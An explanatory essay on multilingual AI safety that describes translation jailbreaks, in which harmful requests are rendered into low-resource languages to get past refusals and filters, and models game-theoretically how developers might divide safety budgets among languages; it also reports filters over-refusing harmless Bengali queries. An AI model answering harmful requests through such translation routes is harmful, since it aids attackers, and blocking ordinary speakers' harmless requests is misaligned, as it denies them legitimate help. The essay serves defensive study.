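# AI safety across hundreds of languages: defending the weakest link

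## How language coverage became a security problem

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and write dozens of languages. The companies that build them try to stop them from giving harmful help, but how well this works depends on the language. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put one question about concealing self-harm to ChatGPT in four languages. The model declined to help in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

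For a Swahili speaker this is worse service. It is also a security weakness, because anyone with translation software can write in Swahili. In a translation attack, a person puts a harmful request into another language to get an answer that the model would refuse in English, and Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, showed that this worked on what was then OpenAI's most capable model. (To jailbreak a model is to get round its safeguards, a word that covers anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help.)

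### How a model learns to refuse, and what a filter adds

A model learns languages and learns to refuse harmful requests at different stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it taken from the web. The collection includes many languages, some by accident, and the model gains some ability in each.

Developers add refusals afterwards. The most direct method is to train the model on harmful requests paired with safe replies until it produces similar replies itself. In one version, safety context distillation, a teacher model supplies the safe replies. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Cohere Labs used this method on Aya 101, a model for 101 languages, human experts found 78 to 89% fewer harmful answers to adversarial prompts. Another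 common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate replies, a separate reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Before release, testers try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming), and the developer fixes the problems they find.

Some of those patches are filters, separate classifiers that read prompts or replies and block harmful ones. A filter can stop a request that the model itself would have answered. But filters also learn from examples, and they can fail in languages those examples don't cover. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 benchmarks (standard tests), describes a case from Singapore, where people use Singlish, the local English-based creole, and Tamil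 on the same platforms. WildGuard, an English-only filter, had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. F1 combines the share of harmful messages that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

Both kinds of safeguard rely heavily on English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were English-only. Datasets labeled multilingual can also be mostly English. Mustafa and Wu note that the filter DuoGuard is presented as supporting 29 languages, but 81.4% of its seed data is English. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* argues that even when a company invests in a model's ability in other languages, the safety work tends to come later and be less thorough, with translated data, fewer raters and less red-teaming. Developers also can't simply repeat the English procedure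 in other languages. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that most methods need large annotated datasets, which most of the world's languages lack.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learns its many languages in pretraining and that the later safety training does not keep up with them. This plausibly explains the model's part in the failure, but the explanation may be incomplete for a finished product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that it remains unclear whether the model, the filter or both fail outside English.

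### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Digital text is very unevenly distributed across languages. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

Researchers define resource levels differently. Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for most models. They counted a language as high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. In the GPT-4 study, Yong and colleagues used a classification that also considers labelled data, which is text people have annotated for training. Its low-resource group includes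 about 94% of the world's languages and some 1.2 billion speakers, while its high-resource group includes about 1.5% of languages and 4.7 billion speakers.

These schemes classify some important languages differently. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource and Arabic as medium-resource, while the GPT-4 study puts each one level higher, at mid-resource and high-resource. A result for "low-resource languages" therefore depends on which languages the researchers put in the group, and two such results may not be comparable.

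Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, by Mustafa and Wu's figure, so its shortage of text has little to do with how many people speak it. Peppin and colleagues trace such shortages to who had early access to computers, which languages governments supported or suppressed, where companies saw a market, and where researchers had money and computing power. Wars and power cuts also matter. When Cohere Labs recruited volunteers to write training data for Aya, a group of 35 began work in Burmese, but their contributions stopped when civil war broke out in Myanmar. The gap also tends to reinforce itself, because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models and use models to judge the results, and both practices work best in languages that already have good models.

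Mustafa and Wu separate the scarcity of data from the scarcity of evaluation (nobody has built a safety test for the language) and of institutions (there are few laboratories and annotators to build one), since a language can be well supplied in one respect but not another. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either group of African languages they studied. If resource level explained everything, one would expect coverage to thin out gradually rather than vanish for whole subjects. Onuoha and colleagues also compared Hausa and Swahili output from the same translation pipeline. The Swahili comfortably passed the dataset's own quality threshold and the Hausa fell below it, which they take as evidence that developers can measure and close such gaps.

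The catalogue Ethnologue lists 7,159 languages in use, but the exact number is unknown because linguists have no standard way to decide where one language ends and the next begins (Linguasphere, 2026). Peppin and colleagues estimate that around 1,500 have easily available data. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, by the Frontier Model Forum's count. Twenty languages would be less than 0.3% of Ethnologue's total, and they are not a random sample. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only 7 mainly target low-resource languages.

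### Attackers and ordinary speakers

Weak safeguards in a language affect two kinds of people, in scenarios that Deng and colleagues call intentional and unintentional. In the intentional scenario, an attacker picks a language because the safeguards are weak there. The attacker doesn't have to speak the language, since they can translate the answer back.

In the unintentional scenario, a person writes in Hausa because it is their language and gets less protection than an English speaker would. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which a model working in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Safeguards can also block ordinary speakers' harmless requests. Mustafa and Wu report on a type of filter that treats statistically unfamiliar text as a sign of attack; in one experiment it blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali. Over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing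 harmless requests, can make a system look safe on a test that contains only harmful ones.

Better safeguards in Hausa would help both to protect ordinary speakers and to stop attackers, but the two aims lead to different choices about which language to safeguard next. To protect ordinary speakers, a developer has reason to weigh each language by the number of people who use the model in it. That number doesn't matter to an attacker, who can use a language with a few thousand speakers just as effectively as Bengali, provided the model knows it well enough to give a usable answer.

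### Average and worst-language rates

The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests in one language and 30 get harmful answers, the rate is 15%. Refusals and answers too garbled to do harm both count as failed attacks.

An attack success rate depends on the requests as well as the model, and it can change a great deal with the requests. In a Chinese example from Mustafa and Wu, ChatGPT's rate was 1.6% on one benchmark and 3.1% on another, both with simple prompts. It was 53% on FLAMES, which uses adversarial prompts written around Chinese cultural values. Comparisons between languages make sense only when the requests are equally demanding in each.

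Suppose that they are, and write *A*(*l*) for the attack success rate in language *l*. With *n* languages, the average rate is the sum of all the *A*(*l*) divided by *n*. The worst-language rate is simply the largest *A*(*l*). Take two models and three invented languages, Velic with 300 million speakers, Ordan with 95 million and Tesh with 5 million:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Velic | 2% | 14% |
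| Ordan | 4% | 16% |
| Tesh | 36% | 18% |
| Average over languages | 14% | 16% |
| Average weighted by speakers | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| Worst-language rate | 36% | 18% |

Model P looks slightly safer than model Q on the plain average and far safer when languages are weighted by speakers. It is far safer for most of these 400 million people, but an attacker who writes in Tesh succeeds twice as often against P as against Q. Adding more well-defended languages to the test would raise P's average without lowering the attacker's success rate in Tesh.

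Real results show the same pattern. When Deng and colleagues sent GPT-4 harmful requests in nine languages other than English, using no other attack technique, it gave unsafe answers 5.96% of the time on average and 12.7% of the time in Bengali. But 27.3% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one language. An attacker can try the same request in one language after another, and different requests may get through in different languages, so even the rate for the worst language understates the danger. These numbers come from a 2023 model and are no guide to current systems, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

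### A fixed budget and thousands of languages

The obvious remedy would be to test and train in every language, but rough estimates suggest how much work that would take. The benchmark that Deng and colleagues built has 315 requests per language, so covering 7,159 languages would take about 2.26 million. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals were paid $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts for RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages. At $19 an hour and a guessed pace of ten requests an hour, writing the whole set would cost a little over $4 million.

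A large developer could afford that. But the sum excludes grading the answers, training on the results, and repeating the tests for each new model. It also assumes that qualified people can be hired in every language, which is much more doubtful. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset covering 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build.

Developers with a fixed budget must therefore choose which languages to test and train in, and how deeply. With a thousand requests in one language, they can measure its attack success rate well. Spreading those requests over a hundred languages might reveal a bad failure that nobody suspected, but ten requests per language are too few to measure any of the rates. Safety training in one language sometimes spreads to behaviour in others, an effect known as transfer, so the weakest language is not necessarily the best one to train in.

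If accidents were the only concern, a developer could start with the most widely used languages and work down the list. But an attacker can start with the least used. This puts the developer in a weakest-link game, in which the defender must protect every language because an attacker needs only one that is unprotected.

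## Theory: what weakest-link games predict

The name "weakest link" comes from economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how much of a shared good a community gets when its members contribute separately. Economists had usually assumed that the amount is the sum of the contributions. But on an island ringed by dikes, the lowest dike determines how well the island is protected, because the sea comes in over it however high the others are. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. Under the opposite rule, best-shot, only the largest contribution matters.

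Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to the reliability of computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences:

- **Total effort:** the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height, and the defence depends on its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

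If three builders put in 5, 5 and 1 units of work, the city gets 11 units of protection under total effort, 1 under weakest link and 5 under best shot. Under total effort, extra work by any builder adds protection, but under weakest link only extra work by the third builder does.

All three rules apply to multilingual safety. The weakest-link rule applies across a model's languages when the threat is an attacker, while the protection of ordinary speakers is closer to a sum weighted by the number of speakers of each language. The best-shot rule applies when a trained refusal and a filter guard the same language, because either one can stop a request.

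### The game between attacker and defender

Hirshleifer's rules describe how contributions combine, but they don't include an opponent. Colonel Blotto games, which Émile Borel first formulated in 1921, add one. Two players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each. Paarporn and Marden (2026) set out a weakest-link version in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*. A defender with budget *X* and an attacker with budget *Y* simultaneously allocate their budgets across *n* points, which here stand for languages. The defender must at least match the attacker at every point to win, so the attacker needs to allocate more at only one. The budgets limit only average spending, so a player can overspend on one occasion and underspend on another.

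In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender's equilibrium chance of holding every point is:

- *X* / (2*nY*), if *X* is less than *nY*
- 1 − *nY* / (2*X*), if *X* is at least *nY*

Take a defender with a budget of 10 and an attacker with a budget of 1:

| Languages | Defender's chance | Defender's strategy | Attacker's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | The same random amount, from 0 to 4, on every language | Half the time, nothing; otherwise a random amount from 0 to 4 on one random language |
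| 10 | 50% | The same random amount, from 0 to 2, on every language | A random amount from 0 to 2 on one random language |
| 100 | 5% | Nine times in ten, nothing; otherwise the same random amount, from 0 to 2, on every language | A random amount from 0 to 2 on one random language |

The five-language case shows why these strategies work. The defender draws a number between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely, and puts that amount on all five languages. The average draw is 2, so the average total is 10. An attacker who puts 1 on a language wins a quarter of the time, and each further unit up to 4 adds 25 percentage points, so an attacker who can use only 1 on average can't win more than 25% of the time. Splitting the attack between languages wastes force, because the defence is the same everywhere and only the largest attack counts. The attacker's strategy limits the defender in a similar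 way, because the attack is equally likely to come in any language and the defender gains nothing by favouring one.

To keep a 75% chance with 100 languages, the defender would need a budget of 200, which is twenty times as large for twenty times as many languages. Paarporn and Marden stress that the required budget grows in proportion to the number of languages. Each added language makes the defender's task harder even if the attacker has no more money. Once *nY* exceeds *X*, the defender loses more often than not.

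Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, reach a similar result without fixed budgets. In their model, each player pays for the force it uses and weighs that cost against the value of winning. They prove that in every equilibrium the attacker hits at most one point of a weakest-link network. They also prove that if holding the network is worth less to the defender than *n* times what a breach is worth to the attacker, the defender sometimes leaves everything undefended. A partial defence costs money and still loses, so a weak defender does better to sometimes give up and otherwise defend properly.

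People in a laboratory play much as this theory predicts. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) reports an experiment in which 96 students played for money with four targets. A successful defence was worth 200 tokens, and a breach was worth 40 in one version and 80 in the other. Attackers hit at most one target 89% of the time in the 40-token version and 81% in the 80-token version. In the 80-token version, defenders covered all four targets 62% of the time (62.5% predicted) and none of them 30% of the time (37.5% predicted). Attackers won 33% of rounds in the 40-token version (40% predicted) and 68% in the 80-token version (69% predicted).

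The exact percentages in the table depend on budgets that hold only on average. With 100 languages, the defender spends nothing nine times in ten and about 100 units the tenth time, which no safety department could do. If both budgets are strict limits instead, a defender with 10 units can protect up to ten languages against an attacker with 1 unit by putting at least 1 on each, since ties go to the defender. With eleven languages, at least one must have less than 1 unit, and an attacker who finds it wins. Safety therefore drops abruptly once *nY* exceeds *X*, rather than declining smoothly. Under either kind of budget, the money needed for a given level of safety grows in proportion to the number of languages.

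### How well languages fit the model

The game assumes that a unit spent on one language protects only that language. Safety training partly transfers to other languages, so the formula understates the defender's chance of winning. If 100 languages fell into ten groups, and work on any language fully protected its whole group, the defender would have only ten groups to protect and a 50% chance of winning instead of 5%.

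Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, study a milder form of sharing. Their defender has resources that work against several types of attack, but each unit can be used against only one type at a time. In their example, the attacker has 3 units for one type of attack and 1 for the other. Suppose the defender has 2 units of a specialist resource that works only against the larger attack, and 6 units of a second resource. If the second resource works only against the smaller attack, their formula gives the defender a 30% chance. If it is also 80% as effective against the larger one, the chance rises to 49%. A translation team that can produce safety data in many languages is a flexible resource, and a team of Hausa annotators is a specialist one.

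The game also treats a breach in any language as a complete loss. An attacker gains little, however, from an answer in a language the model can barely write. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, had a model judge grade responses in ten African languages and responses to English versions of the same prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100 for linguistic quality, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 in the African languages and 74.1 in English. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, scored 86.2 and 99.0. For an attacker, the ten languages hardly count as points on the small model, but on the stronger one they nearly all do. So *n* is not fixed by the number of languages in the world. It grows as models improve, and a developer that makes its model better in Wolof or Oromo also adds to what it must defend. (Dividing a budget among languages of unequal value is a separate problem.)

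A developer also cannot assume that the least-resourced language is the weakest. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

The formula also requires *X* and *Y* to be in the same unit, but a developer pays for annotators, testers and computing time, while an attacker spends mostly time and attempts. An exchange rate would solve this in theory, but the result depends heavily on the rate. If cheap machine translation makes each unit of the attacker's money go ten times as far, *Y* rises from 1 to 10 and the defender's chance with five languages falls from 75% to 10%. In Varian's simple model of an adversary, the outcome depends on each side's cost relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower,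 the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks, but if the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. Nobody has measured either budget in these terms for a real model, so the formula is more useful for showing how the burden grows than for forecasting any developer's chances.

The game is also played only once, with both sides starting from nothing. In practice, the effects of their spending last. Safety training protects a model against every later request until the developer replaces the model, and an attacker who finds a language that works can reuse it or tell others. Many people can also attack the same model. Suppose the defender with five languages draws its level of protection once, and ten separate attackers then each play the strategy in the table. The defender has a 75% chance of holding out against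 any one of them, but only about an 18% chance of holding out against all ten.

The assumption that both sides move simultaneously also fits AI safety poorly. Kovenock and Roberson defend it for cases where the defender can conceal its forces or move them quickly, as with random patrols. A developer can keep its test results secret, but attackers can learn how well a released model is protected by probing it. Suppose the attacker in the five-language case knows that every language has exactly 2 units of protection. By attacking one language with slightly more than 2 units a little less than half the time, the attacker can win almost 50% of the time, twice the rate in the original game.

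Finally, the larger force always wins in this game, whereas a model may refuse a request once and answer it on the next try. Kovenock and colleagues also tested a noisy version, based on earlier work by Clark and Konrad, in which a player's chance of winning a point equals their share of the total force there. The first units of force at each point then raise the chance of winning the most, so the best attack covers every point. More than half the time, the students still attacked at most one target. After the researchers excluded extreme overspending, spreading the attack earned more, at 6.7 tokens against 3.8 in one version and 29.5 against 23.4 in the other. For translation attacks, this suggests that a well-informed attacker would try many languages instead of relying on one. That fits the GPT-4 result of Deng and colleagues, in which far more requests succeeded in at least one language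 than in Bengali, the least safe single language.

### Two layers in the same language

Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, objects that properly designed systems are not chains. A house may have a burglar alarm as well as locks, so a burglar who breaks the weakest lock still has to get past the alarm. A company with a firewall also monitors its network and runs antivirus software on each computer. Hoepman's most useful example is an electronic purse, a smart card that holds money. If the system records every payment, it can detect a cloned card when the same number is used in two distant places at about the same time, and then block that number, limiting what the thief can steal.

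AI services have similar layers. Behind the model's own refusals there may be a filter, and behind the filter the company may watch for suspicious accounts. An account that sends the same request in nine languages within an hour looks odd whatever the languages are. (These outer layers exist only when the company runs the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can simply leave them out.)

Adding layers of defense to each language makes the game easier for the defender, but the burden still grows in proportion to the number of languages. Kovenock and Roberson allow each point in a weakest-link network to be a small best-shot network, which the attacker can take only by beating every layer. In their formula, a language with two layers counts as half a point, so a hundred languages with two layers each are as hard to defend as fifty with one. The result also assumes that the attacker has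 to overcome each layer separately, which is false if translating a request into Zulu gets it past both the refusal and the filter.

A second safeguard adds less protection the more its failures overlap with those of the first. If refusal and the filter each fail 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, they fail together 9% of the time. If they always fail on the same requests, they fail together 30% of the time, and the filter adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case out of ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case out of ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

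Averages over languages can hide the correlation between layers' failures. For example, two layers might each fail 30% of the time on average across ten languages, but 15% of the time in eight of them and 90% of the time in the other two. Even if the layers fail independently within each language, a harmful request gets through both about 2% of the time in the eight languages and 81% of the time in the other two, so an attacker would use one of those two.

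Refusals and filters are likely to share weak spots, since both are trained mainly on English safety data. Azime and colleagues tested both layers. Nearly half of the filters had an F1 score of 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Most of the models also handled risk worse in the African languages than in English. On the judge's safety scale, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 in those languages against 76.0 in English, and Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 against 87.5. The drop for GPT-5.6 Luna was much smaller, from 98.8 to 96.7. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual filter, reports that a filter trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts at a much higher rate than English ones.

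This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't settle how much protection the second layer adds, because the scores describe each layer on its own. To learn how often both fail together, a developer would have to send the same prompts through both. The type of error matters too. Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm in the African languages, while most other filters erred more toward flagging harmless prompts. A filter that flags too much may still stop an attacker whom the model would have helped, but it also blocks harmless requests from ordinary speakers.

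The filter that works best on average may therefore be the wrong second layer for a developer to choose. Dung and Mai argue that it is often better to work on a less reliable technique whose failures are largely unrelated to those of existing techniques. One candidate is a filter that reads a model's internal signals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages even though researchers can still detect the harmfulness inside the model. A filter that used this signal might work in some languages where refusal fails. But the signal is smaller in those languages, so both layers could still fail in some of the same ones.

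### When several developers face the same attackers

Attackers can switch models as well as languages. If one company closes a gap in Hausa, attackers can look for another company's model that still has that gap. Varian mainly studies this kind of problem, in which several parties each choose their own effort and share the result.

In Varian's model, each party benefits if the system works and bears a cost for each unit of effort. More effort makes the system more likely to work, but each further unit adds less. A self-interested party stops when the next unit would cost more than the expected benefit it adds. Under the weakest-link rule, exceeding the lowest effort among the other parties changes nothing, so each party matches that effort up to its own stopping point. Reliability therefore can't rise above the level at which the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost stops.

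Suppose, for example, that *P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> for an effort of *x*, and that effort costs each developer 1 per unit. Safety is worth 20 to developer A and 4 to developer B. Acting alone, A would stop at 95% reliability and B at 75%. Together they get 75%, since A gains nothing by going further than B. Their combined benefit, net of both their costs, is highest at about 92%.

The gap comes from the difference between the two developers. Varian shows that if they were identical, each would choose the best level for the group without outside pressure. Hirshleifer similarly found that contributors come closer to that level under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because nobody can free-ride on someone else's effort. But developers differ a good deal in their costs and what they stand to lose. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one cares very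 little, and in Varian's model reliability falls as such parties join.

The parties can also get stuck below the level that even the least motivated would accept. If everyone expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is an equilibrium. Varian shows that this problem disappears if the parties move in turn and can see earlier moves, since the first can then set a level for the other to match. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) reports that experiments in which players moved in turn strongly confirmed the theory, while players who moved simultaneously got only part of the way to the ideal. Developers might coordinate in this way if they published their safety results for each language. Private information makes coordination harder. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when each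 party knows only its own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

To raise care above the least motivated party's level, Varian turns to negligence law. A court sets the standard of due care at the level best for the group. If the system fails, only a party that fell short of the standard must pay for the other's loss. Meeting the standard is then an equilibrium. In the example above, both developers would go to 92%. B would be slightly worse off than at 75%, but A would gain about five times what B lost. Strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was careful, is not enough in general. This is partly because a weakest-link system needs everyone's care, and full compensation can remove the other party's reason to take it.

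Whether this applies to AI developers depends on who is harmed when attackers switch models. Suppose an attacker uses B's model in Hausa to help cause a disaster, and the public or the government blames the whole industry. A then suffers from B's weak safeguards, as Varian's model requires. But if only B faces the lawsuits and bad press, A may even prefer that attackers use B's model.

In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang call this second situation a weakest-target game. The attacker hits only the party with the least protection, so each party wants to be slightly safer than the worst. In the basic version, no fixed set of protection levels is stable. When all parties are equally protected, any of them can escape attack by adding a little more protection, but once protection becomes expensive enough, a party may prefer to drop out and accept the loss. They find that the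 players nearly always spend more on protection than would be best for the group, because the group's cheapest solution is to leave one player exposed and protect the others only slightly.

That solution makes sense for computers on a network, where the sacrificed machine can be a decoy. It makes much less sense for AI models, because a harmful answer mostly hurts people outside the game. Competition to avoid being the weakest might still raise standards, provided developers expect to suffer losses when attackers choose their models. In another version of the game that Grossklags and colleagues study, enough protection stops even the attack on the weakest target. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to protect fully, as long as protection costs no more than insurance against the loss.

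Attackers also gain from switching models only if the new one can do the job. A poorly guarded model that writes broken Hausa, or lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, doesn't undermine a better-guarded one. The least motivated developer whose models can give useful help in some language therefore sets the level of safety. A due-care standard has to cover that developer and specify languages, since a company could otherwise meet it with English tests alone. If only the more careful companies adopt the standard, their own models become safer, but attackers can still use models from a developer that hasn't adopted it.

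## Theory: dividing a budget among unequal languages

Attackers can probe a released model, so in a more realistic game the developer divides its budget first and the attacker then picks a language. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, or a security game when the first player is protecting a set of targets.

The defender's problem is simpler when the two sides move in turn. In Colonel Blotto games, players who move at the same time usually have to randomise. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that a defender who moves first has a single best allocation and doesn't need to randomise. This allocation makes the attacker's most attractive target worth as little as possible to the attacker, even if the two sides value the targets differently.

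### How to lower the highest gain

An attacker's gain from a language is the attack success rate multiplied by the usefulness of the answers. Usefulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means as useful as a good answer in English. A language where 80% of attacks succeed but answers have a usefulness of only 0.1 gives a gain of 0.08, slightly less than the 0.09 from a language with a 10% success rate and a usefulness of 0.9.

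An attacker who knows each language's gain picks the language with the highest one, so spending on any other language is wasted. The developer should put all its money into the top language until the gain there falls to that of the runner-up. After that, the developer has to lower both together, since the attacker would use whichever was left higher. When both gains fall to that of a third language, the developer starts spending on that one too, and so on until the money runs out. Languages whose gains start below the final level get nothing.

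No other allocation does better against this attacker. To lower the highest gain to some level *k*, the developer must lower the gain to *k* in every language where it starts above *k*, and the rule allocates effort only to that. If *g*(*l*) is the starting gain in language *l*, and one unit of effort lowers it by *s*(*l*), the total effort required is the sum of (*g*(*l*) − *k*) / *s*(*l*) over all languages that start above *k*.

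Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, turned the same reasoning into an algorithm called ORIGAMI. One of their problems was how to assign US air marshals when American airlines flew about 27,000 domestic flights a day, far more than the marshals could cover. In one example, an attack is worth 30 to the attacker if the target is uncovered and −10 if it is covered, so covering the target half the time lowers the value of an attack to 10. ORIGAMI starts with the target that is worth most when uncovered and adds others in descending order. At each step it raises coverage just enough to keep the attacker indifferent among the targets added so far, and it leaves the others uncovered.

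ORIGAMI can also stop with resources unused. Once it covers some target all the time, it can't make an attack there any less attractive, so more coverage elsewhere wouldn't help. A developer would face the same limit if nobody knew how to reduce the attack success rate in some language any further.

### An invented example

Take four languages, with invented numbers:

| | Attack success rate | Usefulness | Attacker's gain |
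|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Swahili | 25% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Hmong | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Safeguards fail most often in Hmong, but Swahili takes priority because its answers are much more useful to an attacker. Suppose one unit of effort cuts the failure rate in one language by 5 percentage points. This lowers the attacker's gain by 0.04 in Swahili but by only 0.015 in Hmong.

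The developer first spends 1.25 units on Swahili, which lowers its gain from 0.20 to 0.15, level with Hmong. It then spends another 1.5 units on Swahili and 4 on Hmong, which lowers both gains to 0.09, where Hindi starts. After these 6.75 units, the rates are 11.25% in Swahili and 30% in Hmong, and English and Hindi have received nothing.

More than half of the money went to Hmong, the language with the least useful answers. Low usefulness makes Hmong less urgent at the start, but it also means that each cut in the rate lowers the gain by less. Lowering the highest gain by 0.01 gets more expensive as languages join, rising from 0.25 units while only Swahili is involved to 0.92 once Hmong joins and 1.14 once Hindi does.

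Now suppose that nobody can get the Swahili rate below 15%, which corresponds to a gain of 0.12. The developer should then spend 2 units on Swahili and 2 on Hmong, to bring the gain in both languages to 0.12. The remaining 2.75 units would give no further protection against this attacker.

The order of priority is sensitive to the usefulness scores, which are harder to measure than refusals. If the usefulness score for Hmong were above 0.4 instead of 0.3, Hmong would come first. An improvement in the model's written Hmong could therefore be enough to change the order.

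### Work that protects several languages

The calculation assumes that work on Swahili does not lower the Hmong rate. If half of each reduction in the Swahili rate carried over to Hmong, the 2.75 units spent on Swahili would also lower the Hmong rate by nearly 7 points. Hmong would then need 2.625 units of its own, and the total would fall from 6.75 units to 5.375. Experiments are needed to measure how much carries over.

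Some defences protect every target at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, compares guarding individual sites with spending on borders or intelligence, which can protect all of them. The closest equivalent for a language model is a filter that works in every language. In the example, a filter that stopped 55% of the harmful answers in each language would lower the highest gain from 0.20 to 0.09 by itself, so it would be worth up to 6.75 units. If a hundred more languages had gains above 0.09, fixing them one by one would cost far more, while the cost of the filter might barely rise. But the filter would have to stop 55% of the harmful answers in Swahili, and one that stops 55% on average across languages may not do so.

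Shared defences matter more as the number of targets grows. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, study a defender who doesn't know which targets the attacker prefers, and Bier (2005) explains the policy lessons in a report of the same name. If *N* targets look alike to the defender, each has a 1 in *N* chance of being attacked, while the cost of protecting it stays the same. With enough targets, the best policy is to protect none of them individually. Bier concludes that a defender should concentrate on a few especially attractive targets or make attacks more costly in general.

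This result doesn't apply directly to languages, because a developer can learn a lot about which languages an attacker would prefer. But it is still a reason not to give each of several thousand languages its own small safety programme.

### Leaving languages alone

Bier and colleagues also find that even with only two targets, leaving one undefended is sometimes best. According to Bier, US security grants after the September 2001 attacks did not reflect this. Congress guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the total for one set of grants, and critics complained that Wyoming got more per person than New York. In the language example, an equal split of 6.75 units would leave the highest gain at about 0.13 and give English more than it could use.

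Bier goes further and argues that a target can be too secure, because protecting it pushes the attacker towards others that may matter more. This can't happen in the example, where the damage an answer does equals its value to the attacker, but it could if the two differed. Suppose a company's staff are good at spotting suspicious conversations in English but not in Swahili. Better refusals in English might then drive attackers to Swahili, where the company is less likely to catch them.

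A similar problem arises if each language has its own team. Separate defenders in Bier's model, like the players in the weakest-target game, spend too much in total as they divert attacks to one another. A company that judges its Hindi team only on Hindi gives that team a reason to ask for money that would do more good in Swahili.

"Undefended" here means only that a language gets no additional money. In the example English gets none because its safeguards already work well.

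### Whether to reveal the safeguards

In Bier's model, the defender does better by making its allocation public. A defender who moves first and publicly can always choose the allocation it would have chosen in secret, so openness can't leave it worse off. It may also find a better allocation, because an attacker who knows that the most valuable targets are well protected may settle for a less damaging target or give up.

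Bier limits this conclusion. Air marshals can't be divided between flights, so if there are too few for every flight, it helps to conceal which flights have one. Secrecy can also help if attackers don't know which targets are valuable and might learn it from the defences. Disclosure could attract hackers who prefer well-defended systems because breaking into them is more impressive. A defender that has divided its budget badly also has reason to keep the allocation secret.

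Powell (2007) warns in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* that spending heavily on a weak site may also reveal its weakness to attackers. If weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, this risk generally outweighs the benefit of fixing them, and the defender does best to divide its resources the same way regardless of which sites are weak. The benefit may outweigh the risk if weak sites are easier to improve.

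The danger seems smaller for languages. An attacker could discover that Hmong is weak by sending a few dozen translated requests, without having to infer it from a company's job advertisements. Weak languages may also be cheaper to improve at first, since developers have done little work on them. The timing of publication probably matters more. If the developer in the example published its results by language at the start, it would point attackers to Swahili. Results published after it had spent the 6.75 units would be much less useful to attackers, because Hindi, Swahili and Hmong would all offer them the same gain.

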